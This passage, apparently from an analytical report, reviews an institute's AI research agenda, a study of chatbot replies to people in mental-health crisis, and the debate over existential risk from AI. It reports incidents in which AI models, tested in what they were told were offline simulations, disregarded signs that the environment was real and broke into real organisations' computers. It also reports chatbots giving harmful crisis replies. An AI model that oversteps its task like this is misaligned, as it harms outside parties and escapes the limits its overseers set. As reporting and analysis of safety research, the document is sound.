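The institute's work on trust also includes a test of how chatbots respond to people in a mental-health crisis. For *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) worked with psychologists, practitioners and academics who had lived through mental-health problems. They defined six kinds of crisis and wrote a scale for rating replies to each, from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). For suicidal thoughts, a harmful reply might encourage suicide or give details of a method. A fully appropriate reply is compassionate, checks for immediate danger, offers help suited to the person's age and location, and follows up.

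The team took 2,046 messages from public datasets and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, sort them by type of crisis. It then sent each message three times to five language models, and GPT-4o mini graded the replies, of which there were more than 30,000. The share of replies with the lowest grade, "harmful", was as follows:

| Model | Suicidal thoughts | Self-harm | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
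| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | 0.35% | 1.20% | 0.26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 0.96% | 1.92% | 0.51% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.14% | 2.88% | 0.47% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 2.19% | 4.80% | 0.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 6.40% | 17.51% | 2.79% |

The last column makes the models look safer than they are, because 60% of the messages showed no sign of a crisis. Without those messages, Grok's overall rate rises from 2.79% to about 6.4%. The differences between models are the most useful result, because they indicate that developers can prevent most of these failures. GPT-5 nano did much better than OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini, and DeepSeek also did well.

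The models had most trouble when people didn't state their distress openly. In one message, the writer mentioned having drafted a farewell letter and asked what else to do before being "gone". GPT-4o mini replied with a checklist for leaving a job. Grok often gave the harmful information after a brief warning, which Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues consider especially misleading for someone in crisis. Even well-meant replies often listed American helplines, although the researchers were not in the United States.

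GPT-4o mini graded its own replies as well as its competitors', which is an obvious weakness. The grades don't seem biased in its favour, since its own replies got the lowest average of the five. Its grades were within one point of the human experts' in 84% of cases, compared with 95% between two experts. The experts also often disagreed about whether a message showed a crisis at all, particularly when it described anxiety. Some categories contained very few messages. Grok's 14% rate of harmful replies about risk-taking is based on only 19.

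The test was also simpler than real use. The models saw a single message with no earlier conversation or extra instructions. A company's chatbot may have both, along with separate safety filters. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. The study also had no human comparison, so it can't show whether a person in distress would have done better by turning to a friend, an overstretched clinic or nobody. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that even rare harmful replies are unacceptable in a crisis. That is a good reason to fix such replies, but judging whether chatbots do more harm than good also requires knowing how often they help.

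Apart from the prediction models that Höltgen and Oliver trained themselves, nearly all the systems in these studies were already available to the public. The studies examine how such systems treat people, such as someone whose photograph a model assesses, a job seeker, or a person in distress. None followed real users to see what happened afterwards. The planned trial of Maike would do that with students.

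## How the agenda relates to AI safety and existential risk

The institute mostly studies harms that AI already causes people. AI safety research overlaps with this work but also covers possible future harms, including people losing control of advanced AI systems. The worst are existential risks, meaning human extinction or irreversible damage to civilisation. Oliver set out her view of these risks in two articles in 2023, before most of the current evidence about them existed.

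### Two articles from 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist.

In *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence*, published by El País on 3 May, Oliver (2023) agreed that AI urgently needed governance and regulation but criticised the letter. She argued that OpenAI had disclosed too little about GPT-4 for anyone to say what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and that six months was far too short to design a system of governance, since the EU had already spent over two years on its AI Act. She objected mainly to the letter's focus on existential risk. She traced this focus to longtermism, the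 view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today, and called longtermist theories "dangerous".

The second article, *AI Fatalism Won't Help Us Deal With Its Actual Risks*, is milder. Oliver, Schölkopf and five other members of the ELLIS board wrote that it was not their place to tell people not to worry about "the more exotic risks", but they wanted governments to put those risks into perspective and give priority to "tangible" ones. They listed ten tangible risks: manipulation, discrimination, opacity, the use of personal and creative data without consent or payment, the exploitation of workers who label data, carbon emissions, false output, fragility, lost jobs, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Oliver's El País list is the same except that it leaves out jobs. Both lists, unlike FATEN, include data workers.

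On existential risk from AI, the articles together claim that superhuman AI is remote and speculative, that attention to it draws effort away from documented harms, and that the call for a pause depends on longtermism.

### How remote is superhuman AI?

The ELLIS board members divided AI into three levels. Narrow AI performs specific tasks, general AI matches human intelligence across a wide range of tasks, and "super AI" beats it at everything. They classed every existing system, including ChatGPT, as narrow and called general AI "largely hypothetical".

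This already fit poorly in 2023, when ChatGPT could translate a letter, explain a tax rule and write a computer program. EU law calls such models "general-purpose", and Oliver later helped write the code of practice for them. The board members' definition of general AI also included "concepts such as consciousness", which makes it a poor guide to danger, because a program that can break into a power company's computers is dangerous whether or not it is conscious.

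By late 2026 the word "narrow" was much harder to defend. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, and estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

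AI systems have also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart to the P versus NP problem. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far.

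The models' abilities are still uneven. METR's time horizons come largely from software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So current systems don't match people at everything, but they are much more general than tools that each solve one problem.

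How soon AI systems might overtake people depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. In July 2025, *Are AI existential risks real*, a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing such research as well as an ordinary human technician. It concluded that there was plenty of time and that more urgent harms should come first, much as Oliver had. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase.

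Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the assessment, used it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) to calculate that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That condition is far from certain, because research could run short of computing power or good judgment. It is still reasonable to doubt that superintelligence is close, but calling it remote now requires an argument, which neither of the 2023 articles contains.

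### Models that broke into real systems

People will not necessarily lose control of a capable system. The most relevant evidence on whether they will comes from security tests that went wrong in 2026.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained access to outside organisations' computer systems. The models had instructions to attack targets in what they were told was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though they did not try to hide what they were doing. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

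Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience with Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and this time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

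None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. The models were running without the security safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, and they were trying to finish a task people had given them. Human error also played a part, so someone who shares Oliver's priorities could call the incidents ordinary failures of engineering and supervision. But the models' own behaviour turned those errors into break-ins. In 2023 people could still treat a system that exceeded its instructions and harmed outsiders as hypothetical, but transcripts now record this happening.

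### Does talk of extinction divert attention?

The ELLIS board members wrote that focusing on a hypothetical existential risk "deviates our attention" from documented problems and contributes to unnecessary panic. This is partly an empirical claim.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three online survey experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total. They randomly divided people into four groups. One read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the risks and benefits of AI.

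The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. In the second, which gave the only real support for Oliver's claim, the extinction headlines reduced people's estimates of how serious the immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

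Participants in every group of the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, which suggests that the public is not in a panic about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on the public and likewise found that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health than to the threat of extinction. They concluded that warnings of extinction had failed to produce lasting public pressure.

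But reading five headlines is different from living through years of news coverage. More importantly, public concern is not the same as research money or a minister's time. An hour that a government office's staff spend on fairness audits is not available for testing dangerous capabilities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes this point about the experiments. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

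Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at what politicians had done and found the diversion claim "largely unsupported". California's governor, for example, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is not neutral, and a few American examples can't settle the matter. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues also concede there may be some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning bias out of training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

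Contrary to what Oliver feared, policymakers gave existential risk less attention at the 2025 Paris summit than at the summits of the two previous years, according to Brookings. A better test would compare spending on both kinds of research, and the number of officials assigned to each, before and after 2023. For now, the claim about public opinion looks wrong and the claim about institutions remains open.

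### Longtermism and people alive today

Oliver described the longtermist idea of progress as creating trillions of digital "post-humans" who live in a computer simulation and colonise space. She argued that anyone who holds this view can justify ignoring poverty and inequality, so long as these don't threaten the future of post-humanity.

This is a fair objection to some longtermist reasoning, but it does not refute the pause letter. One question in the letter, as quoted by Brookings, is "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Someone who cares only about people alive today can ask that, because extinction would kill those people too. Bengio's warnings are about the near future. In May 2026, he said that hyperintelligent machines could put humanity at risk of extinction within ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent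 machines*).

The strength of Oliver's objection to longtermism depends on how likely AI is to kill everyone. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is 80 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive today, which would justify a great deal of prevention without counting anyone unborn. Her objection is almost irrelevant in that case. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss among people alive today is 8,000, and war or climate change would plainly deserve more attention. Her objection is strong in this case, because someone who also counts 100 trillion possible future people would add another 100 million expected deaths and might still put AI first.

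So the dispute is mainly about probability. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Nobody can check this figure against past cases, so Oliver can reasonably distrust it. But she would then need to explain why the true probability is low enough to set aside, and criticising the philosophy of people who worry about the risk does not explain that.

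### Priorities, and who sets them

The ELLIS board members also made an argument that does not depend on any view of longtermism. They argued that societies have to prioritize because the future is uncertain and effort is limited. They contrasted the "remote possibility" of an uncontrolled superintelligence with the 3.6 billion people who are highly vulnerable to climate change, the 2 billion affected by conflict and the roughly 1 billion who live on less than a dollar a day.

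If the comparison is used to rank problems in AI, it also counts against the institute's own research. AI did not cause most of that suffering, and if the number of lives in danger today decides priority, vaccines and peacekeeping rank above work on beauty filters and biased loan models. A ranking that supports the institute's work has to consider other factors, such as whether researchers can make progress and whether anyone else is working on the problem. Existential risk may also rank highly on those factors.

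The board members' best point is that the people most affected by AI should take part in the ranking, along with a wider range of researchers. They were writing as governments considered new rules "with input from tech companies". An essay in the Spanish-language magazine Letras Libres (2026) describes what can go wrong if those people are left out. Some technology magnates present uncontrolled superintelligence as a mortal danger and a well-controlled one as humanity's salvation, then conclude that governments should leave them free to build it because only they know how. The pause letter is different because it called on companies to stop, but a company could easily use the same fears to argue against regulation.

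This point has become stronger since 2023, because companies now hold much of the evidence about how close the danger is. METR had unusually deep access for its study of research at Anthropic and could publish its main conclusions freely. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but without the evidence, voters and most governments can't judge for themselves.

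Oliver also has more in common with the pause letter than her article suggests. She argues that the direction of AI is a choice, and if so, societies can choose to slow AI down. Swoboda and colleagues interpret the pause letter as applying much the same idea, that people will have several opportunities to intervene before anyone builds a dangerous superintelligence and should use them. Oliver's complaint that six months was too short could support a longer pause, though she did not ask for one.

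### Where the two agendas meet

Several of the ten "tangible" risks are also central problems in AI safety:

- **Manipulation.** An AI system that can change how people vote could also persuade its operators to give it more access or to ignore a warning.
- **Opacity.** If nobody can explain why a model rejected a loan application, nobody can be sure why another model behaved well in a safety test.
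- **Fragility.** A model that users can trick into giving false advice may also be one that they can trick into helping with an attack.
- **Concentrated power.** A few companies that control the most capable systems can harm workers and competitors now, and may later be able to resist governments that try to restrain them.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues more generally that present-day AI can make other existential risks worse, even if no one builds a superintelligence. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods weaken trust in public institutions, a country may respond badly to a pandemic or a nuclear crisis. The paper offers a framework and leaves the size of the effect to later research, so it gives a reason to study the connection but does not show that the effect is large.

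The agenda overlaps only partly with AI safety. Carbon emissions and the pay of data workers matter whether or not advanced AI is ever dangerous, and fixing them would not make advanced AI easier to control. Even a perfectly fair and well-documented model could help someone design a biological weapon. But research into how models work, or how they influence people, could serve both agendas. For example, the institute's test of how chatbots respond to people in crisis checks whether models behave safely when the danger is not stated openly.

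### Oliver's part in safety work

Oliver has represented Spain since early 2024 on the expert panel of what is now the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned the report after the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Bengio chairs it. Panel members advise him on the content and promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list.

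*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it creates and how to manage them. More than 100 experts contributed, and the author list includes Oliver and Bernhard Schölkopf, her co-author on the 2023 ELLIS article and vice-president of ELLIS Alicante's board of trustees. Advising on a report does not mean endorsing every judgment in it, so her listing is not evidence that she now ranks existential risk higher. When she joined the advisory panel, ELLIS Alicante presented the appointment as an extension of its existing work. De Miguel, in *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety*, called it "fully aligned" with the institute's mission and mentioned fairness, transparency and privacy, but not extinction.

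The institute has since started SAFEAI, the doctoral research of Diego Miguel, who arrived in November 2025 and whose main supervisor is Oliver. The project deals with the safety, reliability and limitations of language models, including those that accept images. It had produced no publications by the end of 2025. ELLIS Alicante does not mention loss of control in its description of the project, which would fit equally well under the "fragility" heading of the 2023 list. The institute's researchers have also studied weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop language models from giving dangerous help.

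Oliver does not appear to have publicly revised her 2023 position. Her letter in the institute's 2025 annual report mentions the use of AI in armed conflicts and the spread of disinformation, both present harms, but does not discuss existential risk.
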